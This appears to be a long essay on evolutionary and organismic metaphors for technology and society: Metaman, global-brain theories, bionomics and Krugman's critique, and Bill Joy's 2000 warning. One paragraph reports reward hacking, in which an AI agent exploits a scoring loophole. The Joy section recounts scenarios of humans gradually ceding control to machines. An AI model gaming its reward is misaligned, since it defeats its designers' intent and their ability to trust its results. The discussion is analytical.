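Hardware researchers now also use "evolution" to mean something quite different. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which AI agents repeatedly revise the files of a chip design and an automatic evaluator checks the results. The agents completed every task in the benchmarks the researchers tried, though the researchers caution that the benchmarks are controlled stand-ins for a much broader engineering problem. As in Thompson's experiment, people write the test and a machine produces the design. But the agents write their designs as code and the system records each revision, so an engineer can read what changed.

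## Metaman and the global brain

In *Metaman*, the biologist Gregory Stock (1993) argued that people, their machines, their crops and their livestock had already joined into one organism. He named it Metaman because it goes beyond individual humans. Nobody can switch it off, whereas Ray, Hillis and Thompson could all switch off what they had bred.

Stock meant this literally. He called the thin layer of humanity and its creations on the planet's surface "truly a living entity", a community of organisms "so fully tied together that it is a single living being". He anticipated the objection that machines are not alive, and replied that shells and teeth are not alive either but belong to an animal's body because its cells laid them down.

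### The evidence for one organism

Stock's evidence was a long series of comparisons between civilisation and a body. According to the Kirkus review of *Metaman*, he treated commerce and transport as the circulation, telecommunications as the nerves, and space colonies as a future means of reproduction. Stock wrote that a nervous system senses, interprets and responds, and that Metaman does all of these through science, government and business. He also placed Metaman in a sequence in which chemicals had combined into bacteria, bacteria into complex cells, and cells into animals, and people and their technology were now combining into something larger.

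The roboticist Hans Moravec found Stock's case convincing, and in *Mankind Unified, Transcended* he called Stock's examples "all perfectly sound". But the examples can be sound without proving the conclusion. People who rely on distant farms, mines and offices depend on one another, but so do two companies that supply each other's parts, and few people would call those companies one organism. To show that people who depend on one another form an organism, Stock needed a test of what an organism is.

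Unlike Kelly and Hillis, who trusted breeding, Stock thought that Darwinian selection alone could never have built anything as large and complex as Metaman, in which "trial and error are giving way to conscious design". People can test a model far more cheaply than a real structure. Yet he thought Metaman's long-term directions "unfold largely beyond individual control". On this view, people can explain and repair each railway and telephone exchange, but nobody controls the direction of the whole system.

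Stock also urged people to reshape the natural world deliberately, which is hard to do if nobody directs the result. He was cautious about climate, and compared regulating the planet to controlling one's own pulse with a dial, which would soon become a burden because it would need constant attention. He wanted people to protect the natural system until Metaman could produce a self-regulating one that was just as robust.

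### Older roots and later versions

The idea is much older than the Internet. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history by the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, traces the comparison of society with a body back to Aristotle. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a world brain, a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined the noosphere, a layer of thought and communication around the Earth in which humanity would unite spiritually. Peter Russell, a physicist interested in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 and recommended meditation as a way to achieve it. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that a population approaching 10 billion would match the number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen replied that a brain has about 100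 billion, and that matching the number would not explain how the parts would come to work together.

Joël de Rosnay's *The Symbiotic Man*, published in French in 1995, is also about the planetary organism, which he named the cybiont. He hoped that humanity would change from a parasite on the Earth into a partner. George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) is mainly a history, and takes its title from an essay Samuel Butler published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Dyson recovered the work of Nils Barricelli, who bred self-copying patterns of numbers on a computer in Princeton in 1953, long before Tierra. Dyson wrote that he was on nature's side but suspected that nature was on the side of the machines. He thought intelligence might arise in the network of machines without people recognising it.

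Howard Bloom's *Global Brain* (2000) gives machines a much smaller part than *Metaman* does. Bloom argued that bacteria formed the first worldwide brain billions of years ago by exchanging information, and that human groups still learn in a similar way. His account is less comforting than Stock's because, in it, groups learn partly by moving resources towards members who succeed and away from those who fail.

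Kelly, whose model was the beehive, claimed that people could never know what a global mind was thinking because "the design of a mind does not allow the parts to understand the whole" (quoted in Elon University's database of predictions). That is true of neurons, but economists and historians study the societies they live in.

### Links that strengthen with use

None of these writers explained how a network would learn or solve a problem. Heylighen made the same complaint about earlier proposals in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, and he and his student Johan Bollen tried to supply the mechanism. They started from an old idea about the brain, that connections between cells grow stronger when the cells are active together.

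Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, built a small web in which every page was a common English noun. A page listed ten other nouns, and visitors clicked on the one they associated most strongly with its title. The program kept a strength for every possible link and showed each page's ten strongest. Suppose a visitor goes from "mind" to "thought" and then to "idea". The program adds these bonuses:

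| Link | Bonus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| mind → thought | 1 | The visitor chose it |
| thought → idea | 1 | The visitor chose it |
| mind → idea | 0.5 | The visitor got there in two steps |
| thought → mind | 0.3 | It reverses a chosen link |
| idea → thought | 0.3 | It reverses a chosen link |

The smaller bonuses bring new links into view. Suppose the weakest of the ten links on the "mind" page has a strength of 1.4, and the hidden link to "idea" has 0.1. After three visitors have reached "idea" through "thought", the hidden link has 1.6 and joins the list. People can then click on it directly, and each click adds a full point. If nobody does, other links overtake it and it drops off the list. Bollen and Heylighen compared this to evolution, with the two indirect bonuses supplying variation and the visitors' choices providing selection.

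The researchers ran the experiment twice on the Internet, with 150 nouns, random starting strengths and more than 600 volunteers each time. The first run omitted the bonus for reversed links. At the start, the "mind" page offered "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 clicks across the whole network, its top three were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". In the second run, the nouns settled into nine groups that the researchers could label, such as time, control and intimacy. The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76 percent, although the researchers warned that two runs were too small a sample.

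The method also favored words that already had many incoming links, because they drew more visitors, who strengthened those links further. In the first run almost every path ended in one cluster, and the links of words outside it changed little. The bonus for reversed links reduced the problem by creating ways out of the cluster. Each run had about 6,000 clicks, an average of 40 per noun, so the links of a neglected noun were adjusted using very little data.

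The experiment shows that a few simple rules can collect associations that many people share. It is weaker evidence for a brain, since the program only displayed the associations, and the researchers judged the result mostly by whether it looked sensible. Like the biologists with their bee swarms, the researchers could partly explain an unplanned result, because they had a record of where each link's strength came from. They found that at least 6 of the 20 strongest links had started with indirect bonuses and only later gathered clicks.

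Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed a way for such a web to answer questions. Their example is a question about a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A search for those words misses a document about animals that like to touch glass. In their scheme, each search word passes activation along its links in proportion to their strength, and a document's score is the total activation that reaches it. Suppose "dog" links to "animal" with strength 0.6, "mirror" to "glass" with 0.5 and "licking" to "touching" with 0.4, and each of these linked words links to the document with 0.5. If every search word starts with an activation of 1, the document scores 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. A page on dog grooming whose only link is from "dog", with strength 0.6, scores 0.6 and ranks lower.

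To extend the learning rules to the whole Web, engineers would have had to change its protocols so that a server knew the last two pages a visitor had seen. That did not happen, but companies built similar learning into their own services. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) pointed to recommendations based on the choices of people with similar tastes. The company running such a service chooses, and can change, the rule that decides what gets stronger. This fits badly with Heylighen's statement in his history that no individual, organisation or machine controls the global brain.

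### Is society an organism?

In 2007 Heylighen also offered a test of whether a society is a living thing, which Stock's argument needed. He took it from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, as a cell makes its own molecules. Society does this in a sense, because people make tools and buildings with the help of other people, tools and buildings. The network must also be closed, meaning that other parts of the same system produce each part. Countries don't meet this condition because they import goods, people and knowledge. Heylighen concluded that only global society as a whole could qualify.

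Heylighen found society to be closed partly by enlarging the system until it included its own suppliers, and almost anything becomes closed if one keeps adding whatever it depends on. Maturana and Varela also required a living thing to make its own boundary, and did not apply their idea of autopoiesis to societies. Heylighen answered that a hermit crab is alive even though it borrows its shell, so society can use the atmosphere and the Earth's crust as its boundary. He claimed less than Stock, asking how far it was useful to treat society as if it were an organism, and in his later history he wrote that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism".

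In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel (2023), of the Technion in Israel, used measurements to compare human history with the evolution of many-celled bodies and insect colonies. He looked at the size of the largest society in each period, the number of specialised roles in it, and whether its members could survive apart from it.

| Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age tribe | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
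| Uruk, a Mesopotamian city-state, over 5,000 years ago | About 40,000 | More than 10 |
| Roman Empire | 10 to 100 million | Several hundred |
| Today | Over 1 billion (China) | 5,412 (a list for the United States) |

Small groups of hunter-gatherers could leave and start again elsewhere. Carmel thinks this became nearly impossible once cities appeared, because no small group had all the necessary skills. He hypothesizes that humanity is going through the kind of transition that turned single cells into animals.

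The growth is real, although modern lists of occupations are far more complete than ancient records. But Carmel's measures leave out whether the members' interests agree. According to *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution*, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann treat this as the main question. They consider something more of an organism the more its parts cooperate and the less they conflict. Most animal bodies rank high by this standard because their cells descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes, so a cell gains little by competing with its neighbours. People have their own children and compete for jobs, land and power. They can also change occupation or emigrate, which a liver cell cannot do. Carmel lists similar objections, including that people divide their loyalties among many groups.

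Another difficulty with a single worldwide organism is that global society has no rivals, so natural selection cannot remove a badly organised one. Hearts serve bodies well because animals with bad hearts left fewer descendants than their rivals. Heylighen's own explanation of cooperation has the same gap, because he argues that groups with cooperative rules outcompete other groups, and that process stops when only one group is left.

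In 2007 Heylighen predicted a fully automatic distribution network, a computer immune system, a web that learns new associations by itself and a global consensus about values. He expected most of this within 10 to 20 years, and wrote that the failure of several predictions would be reason to abandon his model. Computer systems now learn associations from their users, but by late 2026 there was no fully automatic distribution network and no sign of the consensus.

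### What the members get

If civilisation is an organism, people are something like its cells, and bodies discard cells all the time. Stock replied that Metaman frees its members and brings them food, water and shelter. An average person in the developed world, he noted, can visit distant lands and eat fresh fruit in winter, which earlier royalty would have envied. These gains are large, but farming, trade and medicine would have produced them whether or not civilisation is alive, and they show only that the system has served people in rich countries so far. Kirkus Reviews reported Stock's view that individual privacy must yield to Metaman's need for data, which puts the organism before its members.

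Moravec, who admired the book, thought Stock was too hopeful about people's future. He expected automation to push people out of productive work, and wrote that "our current bodies and minds will increasingly be anachronisms." At best, he thought, they could retire comfortably or be redesigned. He also criticised Stock for ignoring the danger that a failure in a single connected system could reach everyone. His argument implies that Metaman could flourish while the people in it did not, a distinction Stock did not make.

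Heylighen gave the fullest reply to the worry about freedom. He wrote that totalitarian states came from small groups seizing power, and that the Soviet economy failed partly because its planners ignored feedback. Some rules add to freedom, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which lets drivers travel safely. He also argued that a superorganism survives best when its members are varied and make their own decisions. But variety does not guarantee freedom, since the many types of cell in a human body do not choose their jobs.

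His answer to free riders, who take benefits without contributing, creates a further problem. He expects the majority in a closely connected group to press the minority to conform, and describes the free rider as typically "a minority of one". A lone dissenter is also a minority of one and would face the same pressure.

Individuals could refuse to join. Heylighen and Bollen asked whether people would agree to link themselves closely to a system "they only partially control", and suggested that they might have to contribute knowledge to use it. In 2007 Heylighen added that few would give up the benefits of belonging. But the more members would lose by leaving, the less they can object to the terms. More usefully, he conceded that markets cannot correct some of their own failures, so an outside authority has to steer them, and voters can replace that authority if it does badly.

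### The idea restated for AI

Some biologists now ask whether people and AI systems could form a new kind of individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers it highly improbable that humans will become like ants in a colony, but thinks a partnership between a person and an AI device could evolve. Children would have to inherit the partnership, or the AI would remain a tool. Parents might, for example, pass on a copy of the algorithms in their devices along with their genes. If some pairings helped people raise more children, those pairings would spread, and selection would act on person and device together.

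Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a pair that evolved as a unit might not think as one, and asks what further organisation that would need. The older hopes also survive in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025), which combines the superorganism with shared digital ledgers and artificial general intelligence, and suggests that humanity could arguably reach higher levels of consciousness. Heylighen had already criticised, in his history, writers who assumed that a global brain would appear if people just used more technology.

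Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models are not organisms. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and this gives them goals of their own. A language model produces text for others and takes its goals from their requests, so he thinks it has no drive to survive or dominate. By the test he applied to society in 2007, a model would be one of the superorganism's parts, like a road or a library.

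He also accepts a version of Kelly's bargain. People hold too many values, most of them unstated, to write them all down, so he expects machines to make better decisions than people only if "we relinquish our ability to explicitly program values into the AI". Models would instead learn values from human writing. His examples of badly stated goals, such as King Midas's wish, support the claim that explicit lists fail, but they do not show that learned values will be the right ones.

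The lack of a survival drive is also less reassuring than he suggests. In the same paper he describes reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole in its scoring to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted. An agent doesn't need a survival drive to do this.

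## The economy described as an ecosystem

Stock and Heylighen compared civilisation to a body, whose organs serve the whole, whereas Michael Rothschild, a management consultant in San Francisco, compared the market economy to a tropical rainforest, in which many species live off one another and none is in charge. The original subtitle of his book *Bionomics* (1990), *The Inevitability of Capitalism*, was his conclusion. Rothschild and several business writers of the decade used the case for systems with nobody in charge as an argument about what governments should leave alone.

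### Genes, blueprints and rainforests

Rothschild began with information. DNA holds the instructions cells use to build proteins, and he thought books, blueprints, databases and people's know-how did the same job for an economy. Raymond Keating, who admired the book, quoted several of its parallels in *Book Review* (1991), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, which promotes free markets.

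| In nature | In the economy |
|---|---|
| Genetic information in DNA | Technological information in books, blueprints and know-how |
| Cells | "Work cells" that make products |
| An organism | A firm |
| Ribosomes build proteins from copies of genetic instructions | Assembly sites build products from copies of blueprints |
| A small group cut off from its population changes quickly | An inventor who is tired of hearing "no" leaves and alters the technology |
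| A rainforest | A modern market economy |

"The Capitalist Evolution," Martin Morse Wooster's review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, praised its account of the learning curve. On average, the real price of a product falls by 20 percent each time its makers double their experience of producing it. A product that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. Rothschild calculated that, in constant dollars, engine power cost about $6,000 per horsepower in the first Newcomen steam engine and $3 in a modern car. These figures show that firms learn, but a reader can accept them without accepting the comparison with biology.

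The analogy between an economy and an ecosystem is weakest on inheritance. An animal keeps the genes it was born with and passes them only to its offspring. A firm can copy a rival's technology, hire the rival's engineers or abandon its own methods, and its blueprints survive if it goes bankrupt. Inventors also try to foresee what will work, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they will be useful.

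Rothschild conceded that the analogy was not perfect, and he denied that genes make people capitalists. He still called capitalism "the inevitable, natural state of human economic affairs", and thought it was a waste of time to be for or against it. But if an economy only resembles a forest, it need not be natural just because forests are. He also spent the last third of the book on policy, mostly favouring market solutions such as letting parents choose among public schools, which he would not have needed to argue for if they were going to happen anyway.

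He may have meant that economies without markets do worse and eventually fail. The planned economies of Eastern Europe were collapsing as the book came out, which supports this weaker claim. That claim is a reason not to abolish markets, but it has little bearing on food-safety laws or competition rules, which rich capitalist countries also have.

### Institutes, managers and magazines

Rothschild founded the Bionomics Institute, which held annual conferences. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, co-hosted the fifth, in San Francisco in November 1997, and the magazine Forbes ASAP co-sponsored it. In the invitation, Rothschild compared the Web to a volcano rising from the sea, and said "economic organisms" would soon occupy the new land. Paul Krugman, an economist at MIT, received an invitation and wrote a hostile article about it in the online magazine Slate, listing Newt Gingrich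 among the converts to bionomics. The institute sent the article to its own subscribers in *The Power of Ecobabble* (1997), an issue of its daily e-mail, Vitamin B.

James Moore, a consultant, offered managers a milder version in *Predators and Prey*, which the Harvard Business Review published in 1993. He saw a company more as part of a "business ecosystem" than as a member of an industry. The ecosystem included suppliers, customers and competitors who develop together around an innovation. Apple's stretched across personal computers, consumer electronics, information and communications. Moore thought that ecosystems are born, expand, acquire a leader, and then renew themselves or die, and he advised companies on how to become the leader. He pointed out that business ecosystems, unlike natural ones, consist of people who make decisions, so his version allows for a good deal of steering.

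Kelly took the idea further in *New Rules for the New Economy*, a 1997 Wired article that he expanded into a book the next year. He wrote that networks had made the economy "resemble an ecology of organisms", in which companies, careers and industries come and go and no balance exists. A firm that has perfected its product is stuck on a peak, like Hillis's sorting networks, and can reach a higher one only by first going down. Kelly urged managers to give up products at their peak: "Let go at the top." He admitted that a company on the way down is closer to extinction, but he did not explain how to tell which peaks are worth leaving.

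Kelly's central claim was that success in a network leads to more success. One fax machine is useless, and each additional machine makes all the others more useful. He wrote that the value of a network grows as the square of its membership, but then called this exponential growth, which is much faster. Twenty fax machines can form 190 pairs and 40 can form 780, so doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If value instead doubled with each new machine, going from 20 to 40 would multiply it by more than a million. Even the square rule overstates the value, because it counts every pair as equally valuable, and most owners send faxes to only a few others.

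Two months before Kelly's article, Wired published *The Long Boom*, by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden. Written as if looking back from 2020, it described a quarter of a century of growth driven by new technology and open markets.

### Checking the forecasts

Some of these forecasts were specific enough to check.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kelly: many services will become almost free, and attention will become scarce | Largely right. Advertisers pay for most people's search, e-mail and maps |
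| Kelly: ten billion embedded chips by 2005 | Too low. Chipmakers were by then selling billions of simple processors every year |
| Kelly: companies will end up giving game consoles away | Wrong. Sega, his example, stopped making consoles in 2001, and its rivals' still cost hundreds of dollars |
| Kelly: closed systems have no future | Half right at best. Apple let outsiders write iPhone software but kept control of which programs it sold |
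| Schwartz and Leyden: the world economy could come to double every dozen years | It roughly doubled once in the 24 years after 1997 |
| Schwartz and Leyden: people land on Mars in 2020 | Nobody has gone |
| Rothschild: cooperation between government and business makes Japan's economy invincible | Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year in the decade after 1991 |

The Japanese forecast, which comes from Krugman's summary of a whole chapter in *Bionomics*, is odd in a book about the futility of planning. Schwartz and Leyden deserve some credit for listing ten things that could spoil their boom, including a pandemic, a new cold war between the United States and China, and a Russia run by kleptocrats. They were also right that poverty would fall, since the share of people in extreme poverty has more than halved.

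Kelly also quoted Nicholas Negroponte's guess that the network economy would reach $1 trillion by 2000. The US Census Bureau later put American online retail sales for that year at under $30 billion, but its total passed $1 trillion when it included orders that manufacturers and wholesalers received electronically, many of them over private networks older than the Web. Without a definition of the network economy, the guess was hard to prove wrong. Kelly also made his own claims harder to disprove by writing that anything through which money and information flow is part of the network economy.

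Technology shares crashed in 2000. In *New, New Rules for the New, New Economy* (2008), Kelly wrote that he did not "retract a single word" of the book, and that it had never mentioned the dot-com companies or discussed the stock market. His 1997 article did mention the "explosive stock values" of companies that indexed the Web, as a sign that giving things away pays. Still, the crash is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because investors can overpay for companies in an industry that keeps growing.

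He proposed making aircraft safer by letting them communicate with each other and choose their own flight paths. This fits badly with his warning in *Out of Control* about emergent surprises in air traffic control. Airliners now carry equipment that warns of a possible collision and tells both crews how to avoid it, but people on the ground still direct the traffic.

### Krugman's criticism and the replies

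In a 1996 talk to a society of evolutionary economists, which the website Evonomics reprinted as *Paul Krugman Is an “Evolution Groupie”*, Krugman called economics and evolutionary theory sister fields. Both explain large patterns by the interaction of self-interested individuals, and both assume that individuals have already found their best strategy and that the system has settled into an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Economists who turned to evolution to escape these assumptions would find biologists making them too. Krugman thought economists should learn from biologists to treat the assumptions as useful fictions.

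Rothschild had presented biology as the alternative to equilibrium economics. Krugman replied in Slate that Rothschild knew little about either subject. Rothschild had written that orthodox economics "essentially ignores technological change", although Robert Solow had won a Nobel prize for showing that technology was the main source of growth. Rothschild had also written that economists ignored increasing returns, although Krugman himself had won a medal for his work on them. Krugman looked in *Bionomics* for the evolutionary theorists biologists most respected and found none of them.

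Rothschild relied instead on punctuated equilibrium, the theory of Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge that species change in short bursts between long periods of stability. Wooster thought most biologists accepted it. Krugman told his 1996 audience that specialists joked about "evolution by jerks", and admitted that until about eighteen months earlier he had thought Gould was at the leading edge of the field. Krugman was too dismissive, since fossils do show long periods of little change in many species. But even if new species appear in bursts, that does not show that companies do.

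In a brief, good-humoured reply, the institute's writer asked whether Krugman really thought that language and metaphors had no effect on how people picture the economy. On an Internet mailing list, a writer using the name Monty Cantsin (1997) developed the point, arguing that journalists call the economy "overheated" and that a public that pictures a machine will expect experts to tune it. Cantsin was right about the news, and Krugman's remark that no economist he knew thought of the economy as a machine was a little too simple. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a working model of the British economy from tanks, pipes and coloured water.

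Rothschild's target, however, was what he called orthodox economics. A member of the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists whose conference Rothschild had addressed, suggested that he was criticizing only television commentators. The economist Hanson (1997) replied that bionomics seemed "squarely marketed as a substitute for mainstream economics", and that equilibrium in economics does not mean that nothing changes. Hanson had said in an earlier message that he mainly agreed with Krugman.

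### From "nobody planned it" to "nobody should regulate it"

Rothschild and Kelly were right that much of the order in an economy arises without a planner. For example, no official decides how many loaves a city needs each morning. But the conclusion that nobody should regulate the economy requires further premises, which the comparison with nature does not supply.

One missing premise is that the order is good for the people in it. Krugman's own talk contains a counterexample, a model by the biologist William Hamilton. Ten frogs sit round a pond in two groups, one of six and one of four. A snake eats one frog and is equally likely to attack either group. A frog in the larger group has a one in 12 chance of being eaten, and a frog in the smaller group has a one in eight chance, so frogs in the smaller group are safer if they move. In the end all ten sit together, in a pattern that no frog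 planned. The snake still eats one frog, so the average risk remains one in ten.

In a 1996 book quoted in Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy*, Krugman wrote that self-organisation is "something we observe and try to understand, not necessarily something we want". An economy with regular booms and slumps shows more order over time than one that grows smoothly, and a segregated city shows more order in space than an integrated one. The reviewer added epidemics as another example of unwanted self-organisation.

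Twenty years after Krugman's 1996 talk, the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in *What Paul Krugman Needs to Know About Evolutionary Economics* that evolutionary theory gives even less support to laissez-faire than Krugman had allowed. Economists often assume that people who pursue their own interests will serve the common good, as if led by an invisible hand. Wilson wrote that most biologists in 1996 would have called this naive. Selection within a group favours whatever helps a member beat its neighbours, even if the group suffers. Groups come to work well as units when they compete with other groups, as in Heylighen's account of cooperation, and when something restrains cheating inside them.

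By this argument, a rainforest is a poor model for a good society because forests do not compete and reproduce as wholes the way bee colonies do. Biologists still dispute how much selection between groups has mattered, particularly in human evolution, but those who think it had little effect have even less reason to expect an ecosystem to benefit its members. Wilson did not oppose decentralisation, and in *Hayek Deserves a New Paradigm, Not Old Ideological Categories*, he and two co-authors praised the economist Friedrich Hayek for seeing that a society's intelligence is spread among its members.

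A second premise would be that the order does not depend on rules that somebody made. One of Rothschild's examples counts against this. Programmers at Xerox wrote a system called SPAWN, in which computers bid for jobs and those with the most spare time bid highest. Nobody assigned the jobs, but the programmers had designed the auction. Larger markets likewise depend on courts, contracts and property laws, which legislators keep revising.

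Someone opposed to all regulation would also have to show that outside interference always makes things worse. Krugman replied that people do try to control ecosystems, favouring some species and removing others, and that "it's called 'agriculture.'" Farming does plenty of damage, but few people would prefer to live on wild food.

Rothschild's best argument was that nobody can predict technology, which "makes a mockery of every effort to plan the future". This is a good argument against a government trying to choose the industries of 2020. It is much weaker against a limit on pollution, because setting the limit does not require a forecast of which firms will succeed. Krugman reported that Rothschild himself favoured tradable pollution permits and presented them as an idea unique to bionomics, although environmental economists had proposed them for decades.

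Emission permits let an unplanned market work inside a rule. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and a government wants to halve the total. The first factory can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the cost is $500 plus $2,500, or $3,000. If the government gives each factory 50 permits and lets them trade, the first can cut all 100 tonnes for $1,000 and sell its permits to the second at a price between $10 and $50. The total cost falls by $2,000. Officials don't need to know either factory's costs, but they do have to set the total and catch cheats, because the factories would otherwise have no reason to cut anything.

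Anyone arguing for leaving a market alone has to compare the harm it does unregulated with the harm a realistic rule would do, including harm from officials' mistakes and lobbyists' influence. Leaving it alone will often be better, but that depends on facts about the market.

The argument continued after the 1990s. EconoSpeak (2013), an economics blog, published a defence of evolutionary economics after the economist Mark Thoma used Krugman's old talk against it.

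### The political critics

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught at the University of Westminster in London, attacked the politics of *Wired* and its circle in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They argued that West Coast writers had combined the hippies' love of personal freedom with a faith in free markets, and had forgotten that American taxpayers financed much early computing and the forerunner of the Internet, mostly through the defence budget. Barbrook and Cameron also thought the ideology suited a well-paid class of skilled workers and ignored the people who could not afford to take part, many of them black.

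Barbrook and Cameron's history of the Internet's funding is sound, and it undermines the picture of the Internet as something that simply grew. It doesn't settle how much governments should regulate the Internet now, because a government can be good at financing research and bad at writing rules. "The Californian Ideology" offered Minitel, the French state's network of home terminals, as evidence that public planning could do better, but France closed it in 2012, after the Internet had overtaken it.

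In *Kevin Kelly's Complexity Theory* (1999), Best and Kellner accused Kelly of treating the economy as part of technology, and technology as part of nature, so that particular arrangements looked like laws of life. They thought his reasoning was circular, because he had seen Adam Smith's invisible hand at work in evolution and then used evolution to support his trust in markets. The same objection may apply to Rothschild's use of bees. The zoologist Bernd Heinrich studied how bees gather and spend energy as a kind of economics, and Rothschild then found that beehives behave like small corporations. The likeness may still be real, since researchers can measure calories without any theory of business, but part of it came from describing bees in economic terms.

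Best and Kellner objected most strongly to Kelly's statement that "No one is in control." They called this a mystification, because particular companies and people hold a great deal of power. Their charge that he wanted people to surrender to the system goes too far. In *Out of Control* he described a partnership between people and machines, and in a 1998 interview that Best and Kellner quote, he said he wanted people to learn where technology was heading so that they could push back "expertly and with appropriate force". Their criticism that he did not work out what shared control would mean for an economy is more justified. The Kirkus review of *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998) objected to how cheerfully he anticipated a culture that relies on economic values for decisions "in all walks of life".

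The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis had made a more basic objection in 1989, before either Rothschild or Kelly published: "The hive or herd are not societies." The arts magazine Variant later set this line against Kelly's beehive. People can argue about their rules and sometimes rewrite them, which bees cannot do.

Kelly acknowledged that networks concentrate power. He wrote that the owners of a technical standard, such as Microsoft, are "disproportionately rewarded", but that the network economy "doesn't allow one without the other". The following year the American government sued Microsoft. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, and under the settlement Microsoft had to disclose technical details so that other companies' programs could work better with Windows. The court left the standard in place while limiting what its owner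 could do with it, though economists still disagree about how much difference this made.

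## Bill Joy's 2000 essay and the two versions of autonomous technology

Kelly had called the loss of control "a great bargain", and *Wired* promoted similar views for most of the 1990s. In April 2000 the magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might lead to human extinction, and that people should give up some of the research behind them. That July, Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz".

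Joy knew several of the enthusiasts. He had learned about complex systems in conversations with Hillis and Kauffman, and he quoted George Dyson's line about nature siding with the machines. He accepted much of what they forecast, including robots that would make evolved copies of themselves, but he did not want it to happen.

### A passage by the Unabomber

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which people come close to immortality by merging with robots. Joy was troubled by a passage suggesting that people would never deliberately hand power to machines, and that machines would not seize it. Instead, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually nobody would be able to run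 society without them, and turning them off "would amount to suicide".

Kurzweil's readers had to turn the page to learn that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy found an economic version of the argument in a book by Moravec. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, even if the robots were not hostile to them. Moravec thought taxes on the robots could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

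Joy then flew to Los Angeles to ask Hillis about people merging with robots. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may have been right, but Kaczynski's passage also described a gradual change that people got used to, so Hillis's answer would not have reassured anyone convinced by the passage.

### From one copy to a million

Joy worried most about machines and organisms that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He thought the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Their products could also multiply, and Joy contrasted a bomb, which explodes once, with a bot, which "can become many".

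Suppose a device makes one copy of itself every hour, and each copy does the same. There will be more than a million devices after 20 hours and more than a trillion after 40. If a clean-up destroys 99.9 percent of them, the survivors will replace the loss in about ten hours, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. A defence therefore has to be nearly perfect or much faster than the copying.

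The doubling cannot continue forever, because every copy needs materials and energy. Joy feared that the whole living world might supply them. He quoted Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, on artificial bacteria that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". A careful designer could prevent such an accident by making the device depend on something found only in a laboratory, just as Ray's Tierra programs could run only on a simulated computer. But Joy also feared deliberate harm, which this safeguard would not prevent.

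Joy expected that within 20 years a breakthrough would lead to machines that build things molecule by molecule, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose one. His point about knowledge has held up better. In 2002 researchers made a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

Joy and Hillis both knew from their careers that people write unreliable software. Hillis concluded that evolution should write it instead. But Joy, who had spent 20 years trying to make computers more reliable, concluded that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities" and should be very cautious about building machines that might replace us.

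### Giving up research

Joy rejected two other responses. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the dangers might follow those who left. A protective shield, such as the artificial immune system Drexler had proposed for the living world, might attack the life it was supposed to protect. That left what Joy called relinquishment, which meant restricting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

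Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons were hard to develop but would then be easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it never perfected them. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy also described how scientists failed to stop work on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered, although fear of a German bomb had been the original reason for it. He thought the project had built up momentum.

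Joy recognised that his proposal would be hard to enforce. The new technologies were mostly commercial, so inspectors would need access to companies' secrets, and companies would resist. He also wanted scientists to adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

Joy's precedent supports less than he proposed. The 1972 treaty bans a class of weapons but allows biologists to study germs, including the most dangerous ones, for medicine and defence. Joy wanted to limit knowledge, and some of the knowledge needed to make a plague is also needed to cure one. He did not list the research he wanted to stop, so it is hard to estimate what would be lost through relinquishment.

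### Ellul, Winner and the snowmobile

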